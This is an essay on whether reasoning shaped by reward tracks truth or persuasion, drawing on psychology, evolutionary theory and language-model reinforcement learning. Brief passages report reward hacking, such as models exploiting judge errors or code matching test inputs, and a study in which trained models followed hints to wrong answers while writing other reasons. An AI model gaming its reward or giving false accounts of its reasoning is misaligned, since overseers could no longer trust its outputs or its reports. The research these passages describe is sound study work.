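# Does reasoning shaped by instrumental pressure track truth or persuasion?

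## The question and the ideas it needs

Reasoning is using reasons to reach or defend a conclusion. Psychologists, evolutionary theorists and AI researchers disagree about what kind of reasoning emerges when the ability develops because it is useful to the reasoner. It may become accurate, because plans based on false beliefs tend to fail, or persuasive, because people, and now AI models, often succeed by getting others to agree with them.

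A tracker who misreads footprints goes hungry, but a speaker who convinces the band of the same misreading may still eat, provided the others keep trusting the speaker and sharing what they catch. Liebenberg (2013), in *Tracking Science*, describes how a tracker reasons, using hunts in the central Kalahari. The master tracker !Nam!kabe Molote concluded that a wildebeest had slept on a patch of trampled ground and had made the prints leading away from it that morning. Further on he found older prints of the same animal, made over several days, and concluded that it fed there. By then it was midday, so he expected it to be resting in the shade nearby, and he found it under a tree. If he had misread the prints at any of these steps, he could have discovered the mistake on the next stretch of ground.

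The tracker's reward depends on whether the wildebeest is under the tree, regardless of what anyone believes, while the speaker's depends on how an audience responds. Most real rewards depend on both, because a band that follows a bad guide for long enough finds another. Both people are under instrumental pressure, which is selection, by evolution or by training, for whatever helps an agent obtain its reward, whether accurate or not.

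### Reasoning, truth-tracking and rhetorical skill

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, distinguish reasoning from inference, which is any production of new beliefs or expectations from old ones. In reasoning, a person has in mind both a conclusion and the premises that support it. Most thinking is not reasoning in this sense. Inference goes on all the time, in perception and in the control of movement, and people are rarely aware of it.

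A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, and they could not say where the thought came from. Someone who then notices that the bat would cost $1.10, and the pair $1.20, has a reason to reject the first answer and can show it to somebody else. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, gives a common definition of reasoning as the private weighing of reasons, and uses "argumentation" for their exchange between people. The wider sense of reasoning includes both. It also must drop Mercier and Sperber's requirement that the premises be conscious, because nobody knows whether an AI model could meet it. It requires instead that the reasons themselves be represented, in a thought, a speech or the written steps of a model's answer.

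Reasoning tracks truth when it tends to reach a conclusion because the conclusion is true, so that the conclusion would be different if the facts were. A conclusion can be right without meeting this standard. A hunter who announces a lion every evening is right whenever there is one, but the announcement does not depend on whether a lion is there. !Nam!kabe's conclusion depended on where the wildebeest had gone, because an animal that had gone elsewhere would have left different prints.

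Rhetorical skill is the ability to raise an audience's acceptance of a claim, whether or not the claim is true. It need not involve lying, and an honest speaker needs a lot of it to win acceptance for an unwelcome truth. A person can also be good at both persuading and tracking the truth. We can tell the two skills apart by having the same speaker argue the false side of a question and measuring how much acceptance drops.

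Two further terms describe biased reasoning. Motivated reasoning works towards a conclusion that the reasoner wanted in advance. Myside bias, which much of the literature calls confirmation bias, is the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes or has to defend. Mercier and Sperber exclude one case that often gets the same label. A man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers, and looks there without considering his jacket, is trusting his memory rather than searching for reasons, so he shows no bias in how he searches for them.

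### What it means for reasoning to have a function

In disputes about what reasoning is for, "function" has its biological meaning, the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) distinguishes functions from accidental uses with the example of noses, which hold up glasses but don't exist for that reason. A trait may have more than one function. Mercier and Sperber give the example of the human foot, which is used for both walking and running. Its flat stance suits walking better, and they take that as strong evidence that walking is its main function. They propose to treat reasoning the same way, by looking at what it does well and badly.

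A trait's function can also change. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped control flight. So a finding about why reasoning evolved would not settle what it can do now. Even if reasoning evolved for winning arguments, it could still help a mathematician working alone.

Some philosophers don't accept the historical definition. In the 1970s, Robert Cummins defined a part's function by what it contributes to the capacities of the whole system, whatever its past. Critics also object that the relevant history often can't be recovered. This is a problem for human reasoning, since Mercier and Sperber concede that there can hardly be archaeological evidence of what argument did for early human groups. The history is much easier to study in AI models, because researchers choose the selection pressure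 and can record what happens under it.

An ability selected for persuasion may still track truth if its audience is easier to persuade of true claims than false ones. Mercier and Sperber point out that communication lasts only while it benefits listeners as well as speakers, so listeners need ways to filter out false or harmful messages, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. Listeners judge how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and they check whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker without authority can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows, which is easier, other things equal, when the conclusion is true.

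An example shows how much depends on that advantage. Suppose the judge, meaning the person or model whose verdict sets the reward, does not know the right answer and accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The 30 per cent is the judge's false-positive rate, and the difference between the two acceptance rates is the judge's discrimination. An agent that earns one point per acceptance averages 0.8 points when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, so being right earns it an extra half point. Now suppose the agent learns to present its answers in a way that raises acceptance of wrong ones to 75 per cent and leaves acceptance of right ones unchanged. Being right then earns only an extra 0.05 points, and if the effort of finding the right answer outweighs that gain, the pressure favours not looking for it.

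### How reinforcement learning selects behaviour

A language model uses a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

In a common version of the method, the model receives a problem and writes several answers, say eight. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Something outside the model gives each answer a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the token choices in an answer become more probable if it scored above the average of the eight and less probable if it scored below. The process repeats over many problems.

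Suppose three of the eight answers are right and earn 1, and five are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Measured in standard deviations from the average, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every answer sits exactly at the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The full objective, as *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, sets it out, has a second term:

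expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here β is a number the developers choose, and the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began. The penalty is there because, without it, a model can drift into gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

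When the score depends only on the final answer, training reinforces a lucky guess as much as a correct proof. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, therefore describe RL as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence what it does. In their example, a circuit makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near, and if grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. They add that general habits tend to be strengthened more than narrow ones because they come into play on more examples. Checking one's arithmetic and sounding sure of oneself are both general habits. They also acknowledge that when training uses only a few types of reward, a set of narrow habits, one per type, may earn as much as anything more general.

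### Three sources of reward

RL strengthens whatever the score favours, so a great deal turns on where the score comes from.

The reward can come from a check against the right answer, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and in coding, it runs the model's code against a suite of tests. This is the closest thing in training to the wildebeest under the tree, since eloquence has no effect on an answer key. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with verifiable rewards, plus a reward for correct formatting. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its researchers deliberately avoided learned reward models to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the scoring. Verifiable rewards can be hacked too.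 Mallen and Shlegeris note that when some of the tests are mistaken, a model gets the most reward by passing those as well.

Many tasks have no answer key, so the reward comes from a judge's verdict instead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its ratings as the reward. Developers can also use another language model as the judge. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL, says that training against a learned judge teaches taste, while training against a program teaches judgment. A judge can make errors that a model can learn to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with non-reasoning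 judges got steadily higher scores from the judge used in training, but their scores from a separate judge, which the researchers treated as the gold standard, began to fall. Debate training, in which two models argue before a judge and one's gain is the other's loss, also takes its reward from a verdict.

A reward can also come from the results of other agents' actions, with no appointed judge. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on games such as Werewolves. In these games, four to six players conceal their identities and form a majority side and a hidden side. They talk and vote, and the rules determine who wins. He and colleagues call this a verifiable reward because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the game software verifies only which side won, not whether what players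 said was true. In Werewolves, villagers win by working out who the werewolves are and getting others to vote accordingly, and werewolves win when the villagers get it wrong.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use separate rewards to train a model to infer the hidden roles, which they call "social reading", and to change the other players' decisions, which they call "social influence". The reward for social reading depends on whether the model's guess matches the roles actually dealt, while the reward for social influence depends on how the others vote. The same game can therefore put pressure on a model to be accurate or to be persuasive, depending on what the researchers choose to score.

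### Where training and evolution part ways

Both processes keep what works. Some philosophers have extended the notion of function to traits that arise within one lifetime, such as antibodies to a new disease, because the body keeps some variants and loses others. Trained habits fit that description fairly well. But the comparison has two limits, and both affect what an experiment on AI models can show about people.

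Evolution works on a population of organisms that differ from one another, whereas RL adjusts one set of weights over many examples. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) acknowledges that the training algorithm steers each change towards a better score instead of making changes at random, so selective breeding is a closer parallel than natural selection. Abilities are also less separate in a trained network. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) argues that any new selective pressure affects the whole network, and that new variation cannot build on existing structure without disturbing what the network has already learned. A human population can contain smooth talkers and stubborn sceptics under different pressures, but in self-play, where a model plays against copies of itself, the same weights have to serve both roles. He et al. used a single model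 to control both the villagers and the werewolves, so rewards for detecting deceit and rewards for practising it shaped the same network.

The other limit is that human reasoning evolved without any written text to learn from, whereas a language model begins RL after training on a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists this as a notable difference from natural selection, because the model needs to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. The writing also contains many arguments, good and bad, by people with a position to defend. If a trained model shows myside bias, the bias may therefore have come from the text rather than the reward, and only a comparison with the same model before RL can separate the two. Researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities or mostly brings out ones the model had already learned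 from the text.

### Four views of what the pressure produces

One long-standing view is that useful reasoning must be accurate, because acting on false conclusions eventually harms the agent. Mercier and Sperber argue instead that reasoning evolved to produce reasons that convince others and to evaluate the reasons others offer. A more cynical view is that reasoning serves the speaker's interests, and that the speaker benefits from an audience's agreement whether or not the audience ends up better informed. A fourth view, which motivates debate training, is that competition makes true claims win, because a rival with something to gain will expose the false ones.

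## The view that useful reasoning must be accurate

The classical view holds that reasoning gives people truer beliefs and so better decisions. Mercier and Sperber describe this as the usual view, though they reject it. On this view, intuition supplies quick answers, some of them wrong, and people use reasoning to catch the mistakes, as in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

Philosophers have supported the view on evolutionary grounds. W. V. Quine, quoted by Nanay, wrote that creatures that keep drawing the wrong conclusions from experience have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die out before reproducing their kind". Jerry Fodor, who generally had little sympathy for evolutionary arguments, wrote that nothing in biology even suggests that cognition has any proper function except arriving at true beliefs. *Fusions of Consciousness* cites Fodor's remark but rejects it as plainly false.

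### Three premises

The evolutionary argument needs three premises, and each is true only some of the time.

One assumption behind this view is that what a creature does depends on what it believes. Some creatures get by without finding out whether danger is present. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, compare a jellyfish that detects predators with one that always swims briskly in case a predator is near. Detection is the better strategy only if the energy saved in safe water outweighs the resources the sense organ requires and the harm from predators it misses. People also hold many beliefs, such as those about distant galaxies, that hardly affect what they do.

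The argument also requires false beliefs to lead to worse results than true ones. A villager who avoids a river for fear of a spirit is as safe from the crocodiles as one who knows about them, but only until the crocodiles come up on the bank. Quine was also writing about inductions, which are ways of drawing conclusions. A bad one produces many false beliefs, and it is unlikely that all of them would happen to be useful.

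Finally, the person with the false belief has to be harmed by it. A tracker who misreads footprints is, but a speaker who persuades the band to accept the same misreading may not be.

Where all three premises hold, the case for accuracy is strong. People use the same belief in many plans, most of which they haven't made yet, so they can't tell in advance which errors will be harmless. Errors also build up, because each conclusion becomes a premise for the next. If each step in a chain of ten has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 60 per cent chance, compared with about 90 per cent if each step has a 99 per cent chance. Myside bias counts against the view, as Mercier and Sperber emphasise, because people checking their own beliefs should look hardest for reasons against them.

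### The argument that fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues deny that evolution favors accurate perception, even when a creature suffers the full consequences of its errors. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues imagine two organisms taking turns to choose between territories. Each organism perceives a territory only through a small number of sensations, and earns fitness points for the territory it picks. More of a resource isn't always better, since an animal can die of thirst with too little water or drown in too much.

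Prakash and colleagues compare two strategies. The "truth" strategy identifies the state of the world that most probably caused each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable cause has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy calculates the average payoff for each sensation and picks the sensation with the highest average. They illustrate the difference with three foods and two sensations, here called sweet and sour.

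| Food | Share of all food | Fitness value | Chance of tasting sweet | Chance of tasting sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A sweet food is most likely B (a 9 in 13 chance), and a sour food is most likely C (a 3 in 5 chance). The truth strategy therefore compares B, worth 4, with C, worth 3, and picks sweet. But a sour food also has a 1 in 5 chance of being A, which is worth 20. Sweet foods are worth 5 on average and sour foods 6.6, so the fitness-only strategy picks sour and does better.

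The general theorem gives a minimum probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth, taken over all possible payoffs and all possible frequencies of the states of the world. With *n* possible sensations, this minimum is (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is a third for four sensations and about 98 per cent for a hundred. Fitness-only by definition picks the sensation with the highest average payoff, so truth can at best match it, and does so only when both strategies pick the same sensation. Prakash and colleagues count the possible pairs of picks and find that matches become rare as *n* grows.

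The example is weaker evidence against the usefulness of accurate belief than it seems. Both strategies start from the same probabilities, and fitness-only wins because those probabilities are correct. The truth strategy loses because it acts on its single best guess and ignores how uncertain that guess is. An agent that accurately believed a sour food had a 1 in 5 chance of being A, and then weighed the stakes, would also pick sour. Prakash and colleagues also make a broader claim, which the food example doesn't establish. They think perception doesn't estimate the state of the objective world at all, and that space and objects are more like the icons on a computer desktop, useful because they hide what lies behind them.

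The theorem also depends on letting payoffs vary freely. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a related paper, likewise gives every payoff function equal weight, on the grounds that any other weighting would need a special justification. But most of these functions jump about at random. A pool with slightly more salt might be worth twenty times as much, and one with slightly more still might be worth nothing. A creature in that world would gain nothing from sensing salt. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that a sense is worth having only if similar quantities have similar payoffs.

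### When one mistake costs more than the other

Unequal costs provide a different reason to expect useful errors. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, set out this idea, known as error management theory, with the example of a snake in the grass. Suppose one long thin shape in ten is a snake and the rest are sticks. Jumping back from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, and failing to jump back from a snake costs 50. How strong does the evidence have to be before jumping pays? Measure it by how likely the sight would be if the shape were a snake, divided by how likely it would be if the shape were a stick. Jumping pays when that ratio is above

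(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (1 ÷ 50) = 0.18

So a walker should jump even at a sight that is five times more likely to come from a stick. Haselton and Nettle argue that selection has built such biases into human judgment wherever one kind of error was more harmful than the other for long enough. In one of their examples, people judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were getting quieter. Being ready for an approaching object too early does less harm than being ready too late.

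Much depends on what counts as a belief. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so anyone who jumps counts as believing there is a snake. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) distinguish believing something from acting as if it were true. The threshold above is a 2 per cent chance of a snake, after accounting for how rare snakes are. A walker who correctly puts the chance at 3 per cent and jumps has an accurate belief and a sensible policy. In McKay and Efferson's analysis, a distorted belief becomes useful only if something limits the creature's ability to form accurate beliefs.

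A later paper, *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020), supports the distinction. In its model, people receive private evidence, see what others before them chose, and update their beliefs. A built-in bias distorts those beliefs, but they often still move in the right direction unless the bias is strong. In the accompanying experiment, unequal error costs changed people's choices, while a prompt meant to trigger one supposed evolved bias, towards seeing agents at work, had no detectable effect.

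An animal can also be biased and still be good at telling situations apart. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an animal's bias depends on the difference in harm between its two possible errors, while the resources it devotes to telling the situations apart depend on the sum of those harms. Two very harmful errors of equal severity would therefore favour sharp senses with no bias. Explicit reasoning has a further advantage over a reflex, because a person can conclude that the shape is probably a stick and still decide to avoid it.

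### Why many goals favour accuracy

The fitness-beats-truth argument involves one payoff function at a time. Berke and colleagues ask what happens when the same senses have to serve several. They describe a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. If the frog sensed only how good the water was for eggs, very fresh and very salty pools would seem the same to it. It then couldn't tell where to look for fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water.

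Berke and colleagues simulated agents that perceived each of 11 quantities of a resource as one of two colours. They called a perceptual system accurate if all the quantities of one colour were smaller than all those of the other. Each run began with 1,000 agents whose perceptual systems were random, and about 99 per cent of these systems were inaccurate. In each generation the agents made 100 choices, and those that earned more tended to have more offspring, with occasional mutations. After 1,500 generations with a single task, accurate systems were the most common in 8 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent for five tasks and 97 per cent for 2,000 tasks.

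The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. With just two tasks, accurate systems won every run when the tasks' payoffs hardly overlapped, but lost 90 per cent of runs when the tasks were nearly identical.

The result depends on each agent seeing the world the same way whatever its current goal. Berke and colleagues think human perception works like this, since a visual illusion persists after we learn it is an illusion, though they acknowledge that this is controversial. Reasoning is more flexible. A hunter can reason carefully about where the wildebeest went and self-servingly about who deserves the best cut. Having many goals therefore puts more pressure to be accurate on the beliefs a person uses for all of them than on the conclusions that matter for only one.

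Accurate perception can also do better than perception tuned to payoffs when there is only one goal, if reaching it means combining information. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* models a beetle that chooses trees by odour strength and bark colour. A weak odour is best on dark bark and a strong one on light bark, so the beetle can't rank trees by smell alone. It does best when its sense of smell preserves the order of odour strengths, which it then combines with the bark colour it sees. That arrangement earned 0.66 on average, against 0.44 for the best one tuned directly to payoffs. In the simpler version, with one payoff curve, the payoff-tuned arrangement did better, earning 0.67 against 0.48.

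### Proofs that capable agents model the world

Two theorems go further than simulations by showing that if an agent does well enough across a wide enough range of situations, its behaviour must contain accurate information about its environment.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision after seeing some facts about its environment. Its payoff depends on the decision and the environment, but the decision doesn't change the environment. The agent must choose well under each of a large set of changes to how the environment works, and different environments must require different policies. They prove that for almost all such problems, anyone who knows the payoffs and the agent's best policy under every change can work out the causal structure behind those payoffs and its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse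 than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an umbrella gains the agent 1 point in rain and loses it 1 point in dry weather, and we don't know how often it rains. We ask the agent whether it would take the umbrella if someone left the weather alone with probability *q* and otherwise made it dry. If it rains 80 per cent of the time when left alone, a perfect agent starts taking the umbrella when *q* passes 0.625, where the expected gain and loss are equal. We can therefore calculate the 80 per cent from the agent's choices alone.

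The umbrella case has a single decision. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, that its rules stay fixed, and that the agent can see its current state. The agent receives goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of achieving each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The proof uses either-or goals. For example, an agent could satisfy a goal by getting a lamp to light at most 30 times in 100 presses of a lever, or by getting it to light more than 30 times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so changing the number 30 until the choice flips gives an estimate of how often the lever works.

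If *P* is the true probability that an action has a given result, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result that happens half the time and an agent with δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when *n* is 11 and about 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about how its actions work out, though it may know little about rare events. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it performs perfectly. Their assumption that the agent sees everything may not be necessary, judging by the title of a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

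Both theorems are about a model that an observer can recover from an agent's choices, not about what the agent tells anyone. The agent need not state the model or use it as a reason. The environment can include a judge. If the agent's goal is to get the judge to accept its claims, success shows that it has a good model of how the judge reacts, but it could still give false reasons for every claim.

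### Training against a right answer

RL with verifiable rewards comes close to meeting the three premises by design. The model's reward depends on its answer, a wrong answer earns less than a right one, and training changes the same weights that produced the mistake. Training on many kinds of problem also resembles the simulations with many tasks, because a trick that works on one kind tends to fail on the others.

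The method can produce large gains. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent during training. The model had no worked examples of reasoning to copy, yet it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. Some models trained for accuracy also write reasoning that reads like a conversation.

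But a check on the final answer favours good reasoning over bad only to the extent that bad reasoning gives wrong answers. On any one problem, a lucky guess scores as much as a valid derivation. Over many multiple-choice problems, valid derivations should score higher, because they might be right 90 per cent of the time, while guesses among four options are right only 25 per cent of the time. But a shortcut, such as assuming that a pattern in the first few cases always continues, might be right on 88 per cent of the training problems. Valid reasoning would then score only 0.02 points more per problem, and the model may never learn to use it instead. In coding, a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs passes just as a working program does.

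A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers then trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned what earned the reward and followed the hint on more than 99 per cent of the problems, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time and wrote down other reasons for their answers.

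A proof checker closes part of this gap, because it tests every step of a formal proof as well as the conclusion. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution, with a version for the proof checker Lean. A proof that passes the checker is sound whatever reward trained the model that found it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and the checker doesn't test the accompanying explanation in ordinary language. Most of the questions people argue about, such as whom to trust or what a law should require, have no checker or answer key.

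## The view that reasoning evolved for argument

When a question has no answer key, other people are the main check on anyone's reasoning. In their argumentative theory, Mercier and Sperber propose that humans evolved reasoning mainly because it let them convince one another and judge what others told them, and that it only occasionally improved private decisions. Their theory predicts myside bias, which is hard to reconcile with the classical view.

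### Why vigilance creates a use for reasons

Listeners must guard against false messages if communication is to last. This is easy when a signal can't be faked. A stag must be strong to carry large antlers, and anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking. But a person can say that there is honey in the next valley whether or not there is any, so listeners need ways to avoid being misled, which are called epistemic vigilance.

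Vigilance starts early, with three-year-olds already showing some ability to trust competent people more than incompetent ones. Between the ages of three and six, children also learn to distrust people who mean harm. When a message clashes with what listeners believe, the simplest response is to reject it. This protects them from lies, but it also makes them miss true messages, including those that would have corrected a mistake, and honest speakers with useful news fail to convince them.

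Reasons help both speaker and listener when the listener wouldn't accept a claim on trust alone. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of Sarah, who intends to take subway line A. If Martin says she should take line B, she may well ignore him. If he says that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She has to trust his report about the trains, but she can work out for herself which line to take.

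This helps only if listeners can tell good reasons from bad ones. Mercier and Sperber think people do this with a specialised kind of intuition about whether one claim supports another. For example, Descartes's argument "I think, therefore I am" would probably convince most people at once, although philosophers still disagree about what makes it a good argument. Other kinds of intuition produce most of our beliefs without giving us reasons for them. So when somebody asks us to defend a belief, we often have to look for reasons that played no part in forming it.

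### What the theory predicts

If people produce arguments to convince others, we would expect them to be biased toward their own side. Suppose Martin wants to rent an apartment in Brooklyn and Sarah wants one in Soho. Thinking up reasons for Soho won't help Martin convince Sarah, so he looks for reasons for Brooklyn.

Martin should also be lazy about preparing his arguments. He might say that living in Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Sarah could answer that hers would get longer, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that the new route would take her through unpleasant parts of the city. Preparing for every possible objection would take a lot of effort, so it is easier for him to wait for the one she raises. If she says her commute would get longer, he can point out that she goes to work only twice a week.

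On this view, people should be much more careful when they evaluate someone else's argument than when they produce their own. Accepting a bad argument means believing something false, and rejecting a good one means missing something useful, so listeners should be both demanding and objective. Reasoning should therefore work best when people disagree, because they then spend more of their time evaluating each other's arguments. People who already agree accumulate arguments for their shared view without examining them closely. Mercier adds the condition that the people arguing must share some incentives, even if only an interest in having accurate beliefs.

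The theory also predicts that people who expect to have to explain a private decision will lean towards the option that is easiest to justify, whether or not it is the best.

In their later *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe findings that would count against their theory. One is a deep bias against reasons that challenge one's own view. Another is evidence that myside bias runs through all of cognition, since the bias would then reveal nothing special about reasoning. They also accept that the theory would be in doubt if arguments between people who disagree failed more often than they worked.

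### Myside bias in individuals

Early studies suggested that people argue poorly. David Perkins asked people whether restoring the military draft would significantly increase America's influence on world events, and Deanna Kuhn asked what causes school failure. After a few minutes' thought, participants stated their views and defended them to the experimenter. They tended to give superficial arguments and generally failed to anticipate counterarguments or prepare replies.

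Mercier and Sperber point out that the experimenter in the early studies never argued back. People are much better at finding objections to someone else's claim. Kuhn and her colleagues asked mock jurors for a verdict and then presented them with a different one, and nearly all found arguments against it. In another study, every participant quickly found counterarguments to a claim that was not their own. So the people in the early studies probably could have found objections to their own views, but didn't look for them.

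A more traditional explanation is that looking for counterexamples puts too much strain on working memory. Testing this requires a task that stays equally hard while people's wishes change. The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task is suitable. People see four cards showing 4, E, 7 and K, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about 10 per cent of people working alone get it right, though groups do far better.

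Erica Dawson and her colleagues replaced the letters and numbers with stereotypes, using rules of the form "all members of group A are Y". When the stereotype was unflattering and the participants belonged to the group, more than 50 per cent chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in every other condition. The participants who wanted to prove the rule wrong looked for the cards that could do it. Limited memory can't explain the difference, because the logic was the same in every condition.

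Other evidence suggests that people look for supporting reasons without being asked. Asher Koriat and his colleagues asked people general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People's confidence didn't change when they were asked for reasons in favour of their answers, presumably because they had already thought of some. Asking them for reasons against their answers made them much less overconfident.

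Intelligence offers little protection against myside bias. In *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked more than 1,400 university students to judge contentious factual claims related to their own sex, smoking, drinking or religious beliefs. They found very little sign that the gap between the judgements of opposing groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, was smaller among more intelligent students. According to *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Macpherson and Stanovich found that people who valued open-mindedness or enjoyed thinking were also no more even-handed in the arguments they produced, though findings in this area conflict. In some studies, the best-informed people are the most biased, perhaps because they can think of more counterarguments to claims they dislike.

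Stanovich interprets these results differently. He thinks myside bias depends more on the belief than on the believer, so the same person may argue one-sidedly about religion but fairly about taxes if they hold their religious views more strongly. He has also described the main function of deliberate reasoning as correcting mistaken intuitions, a view that Mercier and Sperber reject. The weak link between myside bias and intelligence is consistent with both explanations, because the bias need not fade with ability whether it helped people argue or came from attachment to particular beliefs. Studying questions on which nobody has strong convictions helps separate the two explanations.

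### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people would reject their own arguments if they thought a stranger had written them. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. Participants then saw the problems again, along with their previous answers and answers and arguments that the researchers said came from other people, and could change their minds.

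On one problem, the researchers told each participant that they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as a stranger's. Participants who had originally been wrong were told they had given the right answer, and those who had been right were told they had given the most common wrong one.

When the researchers explained the trick at the end, 53 per cent said they had noticed it, and the analysis excludes them. The others rejected their own arguments 56 per cent of the time, more often when the argument supported a wrong answer (66 per cent) than when it supported the right one (41 per cent).

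The first experiment did not show how critical people had been when they wrote the arguments, so Trouche and colleagues ran a second, in which 174 new participants gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing an argument. Writing the argument did not reduce mistakes. Among participants who later missed the switch, the share with the right answer to the crucial problem was 53 per cent at first, 43 per cent after they had written their arguments, and 64 per cent after they had judged those arguments thinking they were a stranger's. The table shows how often these participants stood by an answer in each role. The last column gives their discrimination, the gap between the two rates.

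| Role | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an argument for their own answer | 76% | 80% | −4 points |
| Judging the same argument as a stranger's | 57% | 31% | 26 points |

This strongly supports the predicted difference between producing and evaluating arguments, but the experiment has weaknesses. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people who had answered correctly noticed the switch, against 30 per cent of those who had answered incorrectly, so the results come disproportionately from people who found the problem hard. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of them may not have been paying much attention. That could explain why they missed the switch, but not why they were better at spotting bad arguments afterwards.

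Another difficulty is that participants who rejected the "stranger's" argument kept an answer they believed was their own. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports a similar trick with estimates of life expectancy. People gave more weight to a number falsely attributed to them than to their real estimate, which they saw as someone else's advice. A preference for their own answer could explain much of the overall rejection rate, but it can't by itself explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. However, participants who had been wrong now saw the right answer labelled as their own, and some may have recognised that it was right without weighing the argument.

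### How fair listeners are

People often seem far from objective about subjects that matter to them. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and his colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite conclusions. Participants rated the study that contradicted their view as much more poorly conducted.

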